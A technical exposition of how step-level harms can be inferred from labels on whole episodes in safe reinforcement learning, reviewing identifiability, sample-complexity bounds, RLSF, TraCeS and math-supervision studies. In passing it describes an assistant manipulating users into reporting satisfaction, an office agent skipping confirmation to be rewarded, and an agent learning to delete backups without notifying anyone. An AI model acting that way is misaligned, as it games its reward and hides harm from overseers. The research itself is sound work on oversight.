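Suppose the office agent reads a confidential file and then sends an email in every labelled episode, and reviewers always report a total harm of 1. The harm might come entirely from reading the file, entirely from sending the email, or partly from each. More episodes of the same kind would not show which is true.

The data may also include episodes in which the agent reads the file and stops, with a total cost of 0. If costs cannot be negative, reading and stopping must each cost 0, so sending costs 1. If negative costs were allowed, the totals would not determine the cost of each step. For example, reading could cost 0.4, stopping −0.4 and sending 0.6, and every total would still be right.

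The same reasoning shows how much room shaping leaves in general. Let reading cost $a$, let it be the only way into the state that follows, and let the possible ways of finishing the episode from there cost $b_1, \dots, b_m$ in total. Giving that state a potential $\Phi$ changes the cost of reading to $a + \Phi$ and the cost of each ending to $b_i - \Phi$. If none of these may be negative, the labels allow reading to cost anything in the range

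$$0 \;\le\; a + \Phi \;\le\; a + \min_i b_i.$$

The upper limit on the harm of reading is the lowest total harm among episodes that include it. In the payroll example, every episode that opened the file had a total of 1, so the harm of opening it could be anything from 0 to 1. In the example with reading and stopping, the lowest total is 0, so the harm of reading must be 0.

Developers who want to find a harmful step should therefore look for episodes that enter a suspicious state and leave it without harm. If an episode's total harm is correctly labeled zero, every step in it is harmless, so one such episode can narrow the search more than many further examples of harm. If every way out of the state does some harm, no such episode exists, and only step labels can show which steps are harmful.

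### Fitting step costs to totals

In practice nobody has the total of every possible episode. A learner has $n$ labelled episodes and a class of candidate cost functions, and can pick the candidate whose totals come closest to the labels:

$$\hat c = \arg\min_{c} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(c(\tau_i) - y_i\big)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the total that reviewers reported for episode $\tau_i$. This is ordinary least squares, with each episode contributing one equation about the sum of its step costs. Jia and colleagues use half of the episodes to fit a step-level function in this way. They then fill in the missing step values in the other half and hand the result to any offline method that expects step rewards. (An offline method learns from a fixed set of past episodes and does not collect new ones.)

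Training produces a new policy, and the fitted costs may give good totals for the old policy's episodes but bad ones for the new policy's. One obvious measure of this risk is how much more likely an episode is under the new policy $\pi$ than under the old policy $\mu$, but this ratio can be enormous. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two actions each, the old policy chooses uniformly at random, and the new one always takes the first action. Each action is at most twice as likely under the new policy, but the episode made up of 20 first actions is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely.

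Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller ratio is the one that matters. Let $C(\pi)$ be the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits any step more often than $\mu$ did, and let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode. If the true function is among the candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted function predicts the expected total $J(\pi)$ of every policy $\pi$ with an error of at most a constant times

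$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates. Learning from totals is therefore no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in $H$, as long as the data cover the steps that the new policy takes. The paper states this for rewards, but the bound on predicted totals applies equally to costs. Developers can thus use the fitted costs to check whether a policy that has never run would keep to an expected budget.

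The proof shows that good coverage prevents errors on single steps from cancelling in every episode in the data. Without it, the fitted function might rate one step 0.5 too high and a later one 0.5 too low, fit every total in the data, and then go wrong when a new policy takes only one of the two. Suppose the office agent can write a draft from memory or from a template, and can then send it or save it. If the function rates writing from memory 0.5 too high and sending 0.5 too low, its total for "memory, send" is right, but its total for "template, send" is 0.5 too low and its total for "memory, save" is 0.5 too high. If the old policy took each route often enough, both of these episodes are in the data, and least squares will correct the error.

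This works because of the Markov property: once the draft exists, how the agent wrote it doesn't affect what happens next. The data can therefore pair any way of reaching the draft with any way of continuing from it. Errors cancel in every pairing only if all the ways of reaching the draft have the same error and all the ways of continuing have the opposite error. This is potential shaping again, and it doesn't distort a new policy's totals. Larger errors can go undetected only in states that the old policy rarely visits, and the new policy visits those states at most $C(\pi)$ times as often.

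The same proof bounds the mean squared error of the estimated totals for single episodes, which helps with a hard budget. Mails come in whole numbers, so an estimate that is off by less than half a mail rounds to the right count. By Markov's inequality, the share of episodes whose rounded count is wrong is at most four times the mean squared error.

The simple version of the method needs good coverage of every policy that training might produce. A pessimistic version, which evaluates each policy with an unfavourable reward function that still fits the labels, needs good coverage only of the best policy. Neither version helps much when the state is the whole text so far, because the two coverage ratios are then nearly the same.

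### The exact price of a single label per episode

The phrase "up to polynomial factors" can hide large factors. Ren and Xie (2026) work out how large they are in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They assume that labels may be noisy but are right on average, and that each step has a reward between 0 and 1, so totals range from 0 to $H$.

Their algorithm, OPAC, alternates between two operations. It looks for a reward function and a value function that fit the labelled totals and the observed transitions while rating the current policy as low as possible compared with the data. It then shifts the policy towards the actions that still look good under this pessimistic rating. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy $\pi^*$, OPAC needs a number of trajectories of order

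$$\frac{H^4\, C(\pi^*)}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $H^4/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case. The known lower bound for learning from step rewards is of order $H^3/\epsilon^2$. For a fifty-step agent, the difference between the two is a factor of 50, apart from constants.

Their worst case is a chain of $H$ steps with two actions at each, deterministic transitions and good coverage, so the extra episodes are needed only because of the labels. Suppose one action at each step is better by $\Delta$, so that choosing the worse action every time loses $\epsilon = H\Delta$. A trajectory label between 0 and $H$ can be correct on average but off by order $H$ each time. Detecting a difference of $\Delta$ against that much noise takes about $(H/\Delta)^2 = H^4/\epsilon^2$ episodes. A noisy label on the step itself is off by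 at most 1, so the same test takes only about $(1/\Delta)^2 = H^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

The number of episodes people must label therefore depends heavily on how accurately they can state a total. If reviewers count perfectly, as they might with external emails, $H+1$ well-chosen episodes are enough to find the best action at every step of the chain. If they instead give an overall impression of an episode's harm, their labels may be close to the worst case. It would make sense to have reviewers count specific events wherever the harm allows it.

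The comparison also looks different in judgements than in episodes. An episode with step labels takes $H$ judgements, so order $H^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes take order $H^4/\epsilon^2$ judgements, which is the same order as for totals. On these worst-case bounds, step labels reduce the number of episodes the agent must run but not necessarily the number of questions people must answer. (In the chain itself, step labels save on both.)

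OPAC's bound, of order $H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, improves on that of Jia and colleagues by a factor of $H$ when both use the same reward scale. Jia and colleagues scale rewards so that a whole episode's total lies between 0 and 1, and their bound on that scale is of order $H^3/\epsilon^2$. An error of $\epsilon$ on their scale is an error of $H\epsilon$ when totals run up to $H$, as in OPAC's bound, so their bound becomes $H^5/\epsilon^2$ after conversion.

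Ren and Xie obtain the same leading order, $H^4 C(\pi^*)/\epsilon^2$, when people only say which of two episodes is better. But this result treats the model of human choice as fixed and leaves its effect in the constants, which can be very large. The error bound in the corresponding theorem by Jia and colleagues contains the factor $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total and the choice model has $\beta = 1$. The number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given error grows with the square of that factor, so raising $V$ from 1 to 2 multiplies it by about 220. The same difficulty arises with severe single steps, which people almost never choose by mistake.

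All these bounds concern labels whose expected value is a sum over steps. Ren and Xie show that the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with $H$ when a label reveals only whether every step succeeded.

### When the sum hides what the steps reveal

An agent that collects its own data has to explore to get good coverage. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that exploring with only totals can also be efficient. Their bound on the number of episodes is of order $C_{cov}\, d\, H^3/\epsilon^2$ when totals lie between 0 and 1, where $d$ measures how rich the candidate functions are and $C_{cov}$ is the best coverage ratio that any single data distribution could achieve against all candidate policies. By their account, this is about a factor of $H$ larger than the bound for a similar algorithm that sees step rewards.

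Their algorithm fits the reward function and the value function together. Chen and colleagues show that the more obvious procedure, fitting a reward function to the totals first and then exploring according to it, can fail completely. A wrong reward function can send the agent to a region where the episodes never contradict it, and in the worst case no number of episodes is enough. Jia and colleagues' method also fits the reward first, but it assumes that the data cover what the new policy will do.

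The bound is useful only if $C_{cov}$ is reasonably small. Chen and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a family of two-step problems with known transitions. The reward of each step is a fixed function of a weighted sum of $d$ features, and the learner does not know the weights. With step rewards, existing algorithms find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. If the learner sees only the total reward, any algorithm that comes within 0.1 of the best policy with probability at least 3/4 needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$.

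A small example in the same spirit shows how a sum can lose so much. The agent first chooses a direction $x$ in $d$-dimensional space, and the best choice is an unknown direction $\theta$. Both are vectors of length 1. The rewards are:

| | Reward |
|---|---|
| First step | $1 + x\cdot\theta + \max(0,\; x\cdot\theta - \tfrac12)$ |
| Second step | $1 - x\cdot\theta$ |
| Total | $2 + \max(0,\; x\cdot\theta - \tfrac12)$ |

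The second step's reward measures how well $x$ lines up with $\theta$, so without noise the agent can calculate $\theta$ from $d$ episodes with different directions. The informative parts cancel in the total, which is exactly 2 unless $x$ is within 60 degrees of $\theta$. A random direction has a chance of at most $e^{-d/8}$ of being that close, which is less than one in 70 billion when $d = 200$. Until the agent happens to try such a direction, it learns from each total only that another guess was wrong.

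This is consistent with the results that rely on coverage, because $C_{cov}$ is itself exponential in $d$ and no data set of reasonable size could cover every direction. With step rewards, a learner can make up for the missing coverage by using the weighted sum to generalise from the directions it has tried to the others. An office agent that picks one of a handful of buttons is unlikely to have this problem, but one that writes free text has a vast number of possible actions, and totals may not generalise across them as step labels would.

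### Low error on the data, high regret in use

A fitted reward function can also be very accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), summarising a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, ask how small the average error must be to rule this out. They measure the error on the training data as a fraction of the range of the true reward. They measure the policy's regret on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the training data that a step makes up. If every step has a positive share, regret is certain to stay below $L$ when the average error is smaller than

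$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range} J}{\operatorname{range} R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where $\operatorname{range} J$ is the gap in expected return between the best policy and the worst, and $\operatorname{range} R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards for a step. This condition cannot be loosened by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$.

The minimum over all steps makes the condition very demanding. The factors that involve $\gamma$ and the two ranges multiply to at most $1/\sqrt2$. If the rarest step makes up one millionth of the data and developers want regret below 0.1, the average error must therefore be below about 0.00000007, and few reward models for realistic tasks will get close to that.

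A reward function with a fixed average error, say 1%, can still make a bad policy look best. If that policy's steps together make up less than 1% of the data, the reward function can overrate them enough to do this, be exactly right everywhere else, and still have an average error below 1%. Collecting different data may only shift the problem to another bad policy. If there are more than 100 bad policies that share no steps, the steps of at least one must make up less than 1% of the data, whatever data developers collect. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in endless styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data will contain hardly any examples of most of them.

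Here the errors occur on single steps, so step labels have this weakness too. The negative results also hold for several other common training objectives, including comparisons between trajectories. Penalising the model for moving away from the original model, as is standard in RLHF, does not remove the problem. Even with this penalty, the data remain unsafe in this sense if every prompt has a bad answer that the original model gives rarely enough.

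These are worst-case results. Fluri and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce such a reward function, and they expect deep learning to do better. The results are also consistent with the bound of Jia and colleagues. A policy that takes only steps that made up one millionth of the data has a coverage ratio of about a million, so the bound guarantees very little for it. For the office agent, the practical danger is again a harmful action, such as deleting a backup, that almost never appears in the logs.

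### Early experiments with mathematical reasoning

Researchers compared step and outcome supervision on mathematics problems before most of this theory existed. The outcome label records whether the final answer is right, which is not a sum of step scores, so these experiments are only loosely relevant to the theorems.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems. One version learned from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate complete human solutions. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for the version trained on answers and 22.3% for the one trained on solutions. But among solutions with a right answer, 19.8% from the version trained on answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% from the other. These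 last two figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed about what counted as a wrong step, but they fit the idea that labels on results can fail to determine whether the steps are right.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model to choose among 96 solutions from the imitating version, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. When they used a reward model trained on step labels instead, it fell to 3.5%.

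Outcome labels were therefore nearly as good as step labels here, but this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that in other areas bad behaviour can help produce a highly rated result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into saying they are satisfied. An office agent may likewise finish more tasks by skipping the confirmation step, and a label that records only whether the task was done would reward it for doing so.

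*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder, competition-style problems. Lightman and colleagues had a model write up to 1,860 solutions per problem and used reward models to choose the best one. The reward model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers. On fresh tests in science and mathematics, the figures were 72.9% and 63.8%. When a label marks only the final answer as wrong, the reward model has to infer where the mistake occurred, which is harder in a long solution. Lightman and colleagues also collected far more step labels than Uesato and colleagues, about 800,000 compared with fewer than 10,000.

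Jia and colleagues suggest that gaps like this come from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in outcome labels. Ren and Xie later proved a lower bound showing that even the best algorithm can need more episodes when it is given only totals, so the choice of algorithm may not explain the whole gap. The experiments changed the labels and the training procedure together, so they cannot separate the two causes.

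More recent results still favour step rewards for small models. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that small language models solved 33.1% of the same kind of school-level problems before training, 53.8% after training on outcome rewards and 63.7% after training on step rewards. Mixing the two did not beat step rewards alone. A mixture weighted 90% on outcomes and 10% on steps reached only 49.3%, less than outcome rewards alone.

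## Trajectory labels when one bad step makes the episode unsafe

A reviewer who reads a whole log may report only whether anything unsafe happened. An episode in which the office agent deletes one backup then gets the same label as one in which it deletes five. If $U$ is the set of unsafe steps, the label of an episode $\tau$ is

$$y(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (safe)} & \text{if no step of } \tau \text{ is in } U,\\ 0 \text{ (unsafe)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

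*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses this label for agents that operate a computer. A detector checks for a forbidden event after every action, and one such event makes the whole trajectory unsafe.

A label that marks an episode unsafe if any step is unsafe is not a sum over steps, so the guarantees for totals don't apply to it. Unlimited labels of this kind are still enough to identify which policies are safe, but finding a safe policy can take an extremely large number of episodes.

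### What unlimited labels settle

Suppose reviewers correctly label every episode the agent could produce. Every step in an episode labeled safe must be safe, because one unsafe step would have made the episode unsafe. A candidate set of unsafe steps is therefore consistent with the labels if it contains no step from a safe episode and at least one step from every unsafe episode.

Trajectory labels show that a step is unsafe if and only if some unsafe episode contains that step and no other uncleared step. The condition is sufficient because something in the episode must have been unsafe. To see that it is necessary, suppose every unsafe episode that contains an uncleared step $x$ also contains another uncleared step. Then the labels are consistent with all uncleared steps being unsafe, and also with all of them except $x$ being unsafe. As long as this holds, collecting more labels can't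 determine whether $x$ is unsafe.

Suppose the office agent lists some files, deletes a backup and writes a report, and the episode is labeled unsafe. Whether the labels can identify the deletion as the unsafe step depends on what the state records. If the state does not show that the backup is gone, writing the report is the same step as in many safe episodes, so it must be safe. Listing the files also occurs in safe episodes, so the deletion must be the unsafe step.

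If the state does show that the backup is gone, writing the report in that state is a different step from writing it with the backup intact. That step occurs only after a deletion, so no safe episode can show that it is safe. The labels then fit equally well whether the deletion is unsafe, writing the report afterwards is unsafe, or both are. A label on an episode that ends right after the deletion, or on the log up to that point, would show whether the deletion is unsafe, because no later step could explain the label.

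The confirmation rule works similarly. Here the state includes the sent mail folder and the bit for an unconfirmed read of a confidential file.

| Step | Safe episode that contains it | What the labels settle |
|---|---|---|
| Read a confidential file | Read, ask the user, send after confirmation | Safe |
| Send outside after confirmation | The same episode | Safe |
| Send outside without confirmation | None | Unsafe if an episode can end there, otherwise undetermined |
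| Archive the wrongly sent mail | None | Undetermined |

Any lasting trace of a violation in the state, such as the copy in the sent folder, makes the later steps impossible to clear.

### When the remaining ambiguity does harm

All the sets that fit the labels classify the same possible episodes as unsafe. So whichever of these sets is used, each policy has the same rate of unsafe episodes, and the same policies never break the rule.

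Developers can even forbid every uncleared step without ruling out any safe episode, because these steps occur only in unsafe episodes. This also keeps the agent out of dead ends, such as the racing driver's position one metre from the wall. Braking there does no harm in itself, but it stays uncleared because every episode that contains it ends in a crash.

The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose the office software makes the agent notify an administrator after every deletion, so that deletions and notices always occur together. Forbidding only the notices then fits the labels as well as forbidding only the deletions. If the company later drops the notices, an agent that has learned to avoid only notices can delete backups freely. Forbidding both would prevent this, but the agent would then refuse to notify the administrator when an employee deletes an outdated backup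 by hand and asks it to send the notice.

A change in the agent can have the same effect, because in practice reviewers see only the episodes that the current policy produces. The agent may always send the notice even though nothing forces it to. If the learned rule forbids only the notice, further training will teach the agent to delete backups without telling anyone. Reviewers can correct the rule only if they are still labelling then.

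### Predicting the label takes few episodes

Learning from labels like these is called multiple-instance learning. The learner receives bags of items, and a bag is positive if at least one of its items is. In the drug-design problem that gave rise to the field, a bag is a molecule and its items are the shapes it can take. Chemists can test whether the molecule binds to a target, but not which shape binds. For the office agent, a bag is an episode, an item is a step, and "positive" means unsafe.

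Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, prove that longer episodes make the label only slightly harder to predict. They measure difficulty by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of rules can label in every possible way. The number of labelled examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to it. If the rules for single steps have VC dimension $d$ and an episode has at most $r$ steps, the VC dimension of the resulting rules for episodes is at most

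$$\max\{16,\; 2d\log_2(2er)\},$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. With $d=10$, the bound is about 162 for episodes of 50 steps and about 228 for episodes of 500 steps.

The logarithm comes from a counting argument. Two step rules that agree on every step in a set of episodes also agree on the episodes, so $m$ episodes of $r$ steps can receive at most as many different labellings as their $mr$ steps can. That number grows only like $(mr)^d$, whereas labelling the episodes in every possible way requires $2^m$ labellings. Since $2^m$ soon outgrows $(mr)^d$, the rules can produce every labelling only if $m$ is not much larger than $d\log r$. Sabato and Tishby also show that this logarithmic growth is unavoidable for some classes of rules. For certain kinds of margin-based learning, their bounds contain higher powers of the logarithm.

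A problem that needs few labels can still be slow to solve. Sabato and Tishby cite a proof of this for one simple class of rules, which mark an item as positive if each of its features lies in some range. The proof shows that no algorithm can handle both large bags and many features efficiently unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The theorem also doesn't cover single steps. If every bag contains one positive and one negative item, they point out, every bag is positive and the labels never show which item is which. A learner can predict those labels perfectly without being able to tell which items are positive, just as with the deletions and notices.

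### Finding a safe policy can take exponentially many

Ren and Xie prove that an easy-to-predict label can be almost useless for learning what to do. Their example is again a chain of $H$ steps with two actions at each, but now one action is right and the other wrong. The state shows only how far along the chain the agent is. An episode succeeds if all $H$ actions are right. The learner does not know which actions are right, and its data come from a policy that chooses at random.

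For any learner with $n$ labelled episodes, there is a version of the chain in which its final policy falls short of the best success rate, which is 1, by an expected amount of at least

$$\tfrac14\left(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\right).$$

Bringing the shortfall below 1/8 therefore takes more than $2^{H-2}$ episodes. That is about 262,000 for 20 steps and 281 trillion for 50.

The proof compares two candidate sequences of right actions. The labels depend on which sequence is correct only when an episode follows one of the two exactly, which happens with probability $2 \cdot 2^{-H}$. Until then, a learner cannot tell which sequence is correct. A policy that favours the wrong action at any step succeeds at most half the time, so the learner must do badly on at least one of the two sequences.

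Unlimited labels would still identify the rule completely, so the only obstacle is the number of labels needed. The one successful episode shows that all the right actions are safe, and for each wrong action there is an episode in which it is the only mistake. Letting the agent choose its own episodes would not help much, because each failure rules out just one of the $2^H$ sequences. But if reviewers also marked the first mistake, each failed episode would reveal at least one more right action, and 20 episodes would be enough for a chain of 20 steps.

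This is consistent with Sabato and Tishby's theorem because the two results have different goals. Sabato and Tishby want to correctly label new episodes from the same source as the data. In the chain, always predicting failure is wrong for only one episode in $2^H$, and a learner could settle on that prediction after seeing a few failures. But the prediction doesn't show which actions to take. Ren and Xie want a policy that succeeds, and such a policy has to produce the episode that the data almost never contain.

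The data cover single steps well but whole episodes badly, as in the earlier example of a random policy with two actions per step. When each label is a total over the steps, good coverage of single steps is enough, because every total carries some information about every step. With an all-or-nothing label, the choice at one step affects the label only if all the other choices are right, so the data must contain the whole successful sequence often enough.

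Ren and Xie measure how much information a label loses in this way with the coefficient

$$\kappa = \sup_{r \neq r'} \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}\big[(r_h - r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(R(\tau; r) - R(\tau; r'))^2\big]}.$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are two candidate reward functions for steps, $R$ is the outcome each one predicts for an episode, and the averages are over the data. The coefficient is large if two candidates differ a lot on steps but very little on outcomes. In the chain, two candidates that differ at every step give a numerator of $H$. Their predicted outcomes differ for only two of the $2^H$ sequences, so the ratio is $H\,2^{H-1}$, or about 10 million for 20 steps. If the label were the number of right actions, the ratio for the same two candidates would be 1.

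If two candidates predict the same outcome for every episode, $\kappa$ is infinite and no amount of data can separate them. When $\kappa$ is finite, a version of OPAC can find a good policy if the learner knows how step results combine into the outcome and some other conditions hold. The number of trajectories in the guarantee grows in proportion to $\kappa$ and to a second coefficient, which measures information lost when the algorithm plans backwards from the end of an episode.

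How hard it is to identify unsafe actions from episode labels depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. With 20 steps and a 50% chance of a mistake at each, about one episode in a million is clean. With a 1% chance, about 82% are clean, and roughly nine in ten of the rest contain exactly one mistake. In the chain, the first clean episode would show that all the right actions are safe, and each episode with a single mistake would then identify one wrong action. At that rate, a thousand labelled episodes would have a better than 99% chance of identifying all 20 wrong actions. Yes-or-no labels on whole episodes therefore work much better for an agent that already makes few mistakes than for one starting from scratch.

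### RLSF gives each step its episode's label

Realistic agents rarely repeat a step exactly, so developers train a neural network to estimate how safe each step is. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents an algorithm that does this, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback). The evaluator watches an episode and then labels segments of it, marking a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. A segment can be any length from one step to the whole episode.

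Let $p_t$ be the network's estimate of the probability that step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its estimated probability of being safe is the product of the $p_t$. With $y=1$ for a safe segment, the natural loss is

$$-\,y\log\prod_t p_t \;-\; (1-y)\log\Big(1-\prod_t p_t\Big).$$

In long segments the product collapses towards zero. If the network gives each of 500 steps a 90% chance of being safe, the product is about $10^{-23}$. When Chirra and colleagues tried training on this loss, the gradients soon vanished or exploded. RLSF therefore uses a simpler loss that gives every step the label of its segment:

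$$-\sum_t \big[\,y\log p_t + (1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\big].$$

This is ordinary classification in which only safe steps can be mislabeled, because each step gets its segment's label and one unsafe step makes the whole segment unsafe. The best solution sets $p_t$ to the fraction of the step's appearances that were in safe segments, and RLSF treats the step as unsafe if that fraction is below one half.

This means RLSF does not apply the clearing rule. If a step appears in 40 safe episodes and 60 unsafe ones, any one of the safe episodes proves it safe, yet RLSF classifies it as unsafe. If the office agent opens its mailbox at the start of every episode, RLSF will classify opening the mailbox as unsafe once more than half of the episodes are unsafe. But the majority rule is better when labels contain errors, because one wrong "safe" label cannot clear a dangerous step.

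Chirra and colleagues prove that, with correct labels and every step present in the data, these mistakes never make a policy's inferred cost lower than its true cost. A policy that meets the limit on inferred cost therefore also meets the limit on true cost. They expect the overestimate to shrink with more data, but if the agent's behaviour stays the same, more data only makes the estimates of the same shares more precise. The shares improve when the agent produces a higher proportion of safe segments or when the segments get shorter, and only one-step segments are certain to remove the overestimate.

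In seven simulated robot environments, RLSF used labels that each covered a whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. A script generated the labels from the true costs. In Point Circle, where a robot has to circle an area without crossing two boundaries, 1.9% of RLSF's steps were unsafe. Two methods that imitate good episodes and avoid bad ones had rates of 11.4% and 35.2%, even though they received a label for every training episode. RLSF's average return was 36.4, compared with 45.3 for the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard training method that was given the true costs. RLSF needed about 890 labelled episodes, because it requests labels only for episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states.

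An unsafe-step rate of 1.9% is low, but it means an average of nine or ten unsafe steps per 500-step episode. If one bad step makes an episode unsafe, the agent could still be failing in most of its episodes.

Chirra and colleagues also tested whether the learned costs transfer to a different agent, using the costs learned in Point Circle to train a four-legged robot on the same task. The robot had an average return of 2.00 and an unsafe-step rate of 0.18%, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% when they trained it on the true costs. The learned costs depended only on information about the task, such as the distance to the boundary, and not on the robot's own movements. This presumably helped, since it left fewer irrelevant features that the network could wrongly associate with unsafe episodes.

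Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels for RLSF in two cases where long segments were unsuitable. In environments with small obstacles, the robot touched an obstacle so briefly that the network could not identify the unsafe steps. In a driving simulator, the untrained agent drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe, much as in Ren and Xie's chain.

Overestimates can also persist. If RLSF wrongly classifies a region as dangerous, the agent stays away and never collects the safe episodes that would correct the mistake. An underestimate tends to correct itself because the agent enters the region and gets new labels. Chirra and colleagues suspect this is one reason agents became too cautious when RLSF kept only recent feedback.

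Sometimes developers have no episodes that they know to be safe, so no label can show that a step is safe. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses a few episodes known to be risky and a large unlabelled collection that mixes safe and risky ones. It learns step costs that give groups of risky episodes a higher average total than groups of unlabelled ones. It therefore depends on risky steps being more common in the risky episodes than in the unlabelled ones, and it again treats harm as a sum over steps.

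### TraCeS looks for the drop in probability

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses the natural loss that RLSF abandoned. It learns from labels that show whether an episode has broken the rule by a given point, and assumes that later actions cannot undo a violation. This covers both a single forbidden step and an exceeded budget. The method does not need to be given the costs or the limit.

A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the episode from step to step, gives each step a factor $q_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors up to a given step is the estimated probability that the agent has not yet broken the rule. A factor near 0 lowers this probability sharply, while a factor near 1 barely changes it. Low and colleagues keep $\log q_t$ from falling below $-7$ so that training stays stable.

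Under this loss, a safe label still clears every step, because the product can be close to 1 only if every factor is. In an unsafe episode, the network can place the drop on any step that no safe episode has cleared, and which one it picks depends on its inductive biases. Since the factors depend on the summary, the network can also learn to treat the same email differently depending on whether the user has confirmed it, even if the state has no bit for confirmation.

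TraCeS then uses $-\log q_t$ as the cost of a step and trains the policy under the constraint

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\log q_t\Big] \le -\log d,$$

where $d$ is the share of episodes that should be acceptable, usually 0.9. The average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so a policy that meets this constraint has an average estimated probability of at least $d$. Whether 90% of its episodes really are acceptable depends on how accurate the estimates are.

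Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks in which an episode was acceptable if its total cost was at most 25. The labels therefore record whether an episode stayed within a budget, and an episode with 25 unsafe steps still passes. In most of the experiments, the evaluator gave a label every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks, which makes 20 to 50 labels for a full episode.

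TraCeS kept the average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks. A simpler method that also had to learn both the costs and the limit stayed below 25 on five. That method has its own identifiability problem, because adding the same amount to the limit and to every episode's total leaves its predictions unchanged. RLSF, which was given the limit, stayed below 25 on seven of the eight tasks it could run. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded 25 on five of the 12 tasks even though it was given the true costs, so learning the costs is only part of the difficulty. These are averages (24.7 for TraCeS on one task), so single episodes may still have gone over the limit.

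The learned costs tended to peak around the step at which the running total passed 25. The step that breaks a budget is no more harmful than the ones that used it up, although it is a sensible place to look for the violation. If the office agent sends eleven outside emails, the eleventh may receive most of the learned cost. Low and colleagues describe the learned costs as useful for control, not as a recovery of the hidden true costs.

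With fewer labels per episode, TraCeS became less reliable. Using 1,000 labelled episodes and a label every 100 steps, it went over the limit on two of four tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, with average costs of 26.3 and 28.0. With a single label at the end of each of 5,000 episodes, it stayed within the limit on two of four tasks, but on a third, HalfCheetah, the average cost was 50.8. Wrong labels also raised the average cost on Hopper, from 18.0 with correct labels to 33.9 when 5% were wrong and 49.0 when 20% were. They had less effect on the other three tasks in that test. Like RLSF, TraCeS allows violations during training, so it suits a simulator better than an office with real backups.

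Low and colleagues also ran a small experiment with human labels, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to stay upright for 150 steps. A single fall at any point made the whole episode unsafe. An annotator labelled 100 episodes for each of three training runs per method, and later judged ten new episodes from each run without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Episodes without a fall | Standard deviation across runs |
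|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 66.7% | 17.0 |
| RLSF | 50.0% | 8.2 |
| Simpler method that learns costs and limit | 33.3% | 26.2 |

TraCeS did best, but its lead over RLSF is only 20 clean episodes out of 30 against 15 out of 30, which could easily be chance. Even with TraCeS, the robot fell in a third of its episodes.

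## What labels on a whole policy recover

Policy labels, such as "this agent is safe enough" or "agent A is safer than agent B", can determine averages and rates that a ranking of single episodes cannot. But they provide little information about which steps cause harm, and when harm is rare, a single reliable label can require tens of thousands of episodes.

### What a ranking of episodes leaves out

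Suppose agent A does 1 unit of harm in every episode. Agent B does none in 90% of its episodes, and in the other 10% it does either 2 units or 100.

| | B's bad episodes cost 2 | B's bad episodes cost 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of A | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost of B | 0.2 | 10 |
| Episodes from best to worst | B's clean ones, A's, B's bad ones | The same |
| Comparisons that B's episode wins | 90% | 90% |

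B is five times safer than A in one case and ten times more harmful in the other. People who compare single episodes without error give the same answers in both, so even unlimited comparisons cannot show which agent is safer. (Boltzmann noise would help here, because people would sometimes prefer an episode that costs 2 to one that costs 1, but practically never one that costs 100.)

Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons of complete episodes always leave at least three things undetermined: potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, the overall scale, and the costs of unreachable transitions. Replacing a cost of 2 with a cost of 100 is a further change that the comparisons do not detect.

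In some environments, error-free comparisons of fragments of any length reveal more than the order of the costs. At best they fix the cost of every possible transition up to a common scale, but only if small harms can add up within one fragment. For example, comparing one of B's bad events with fifty of A's in a row shows whether B's event costs more than 50 times as much as one of A's, but this comparison is impossible if no run can contain more than one of A's.

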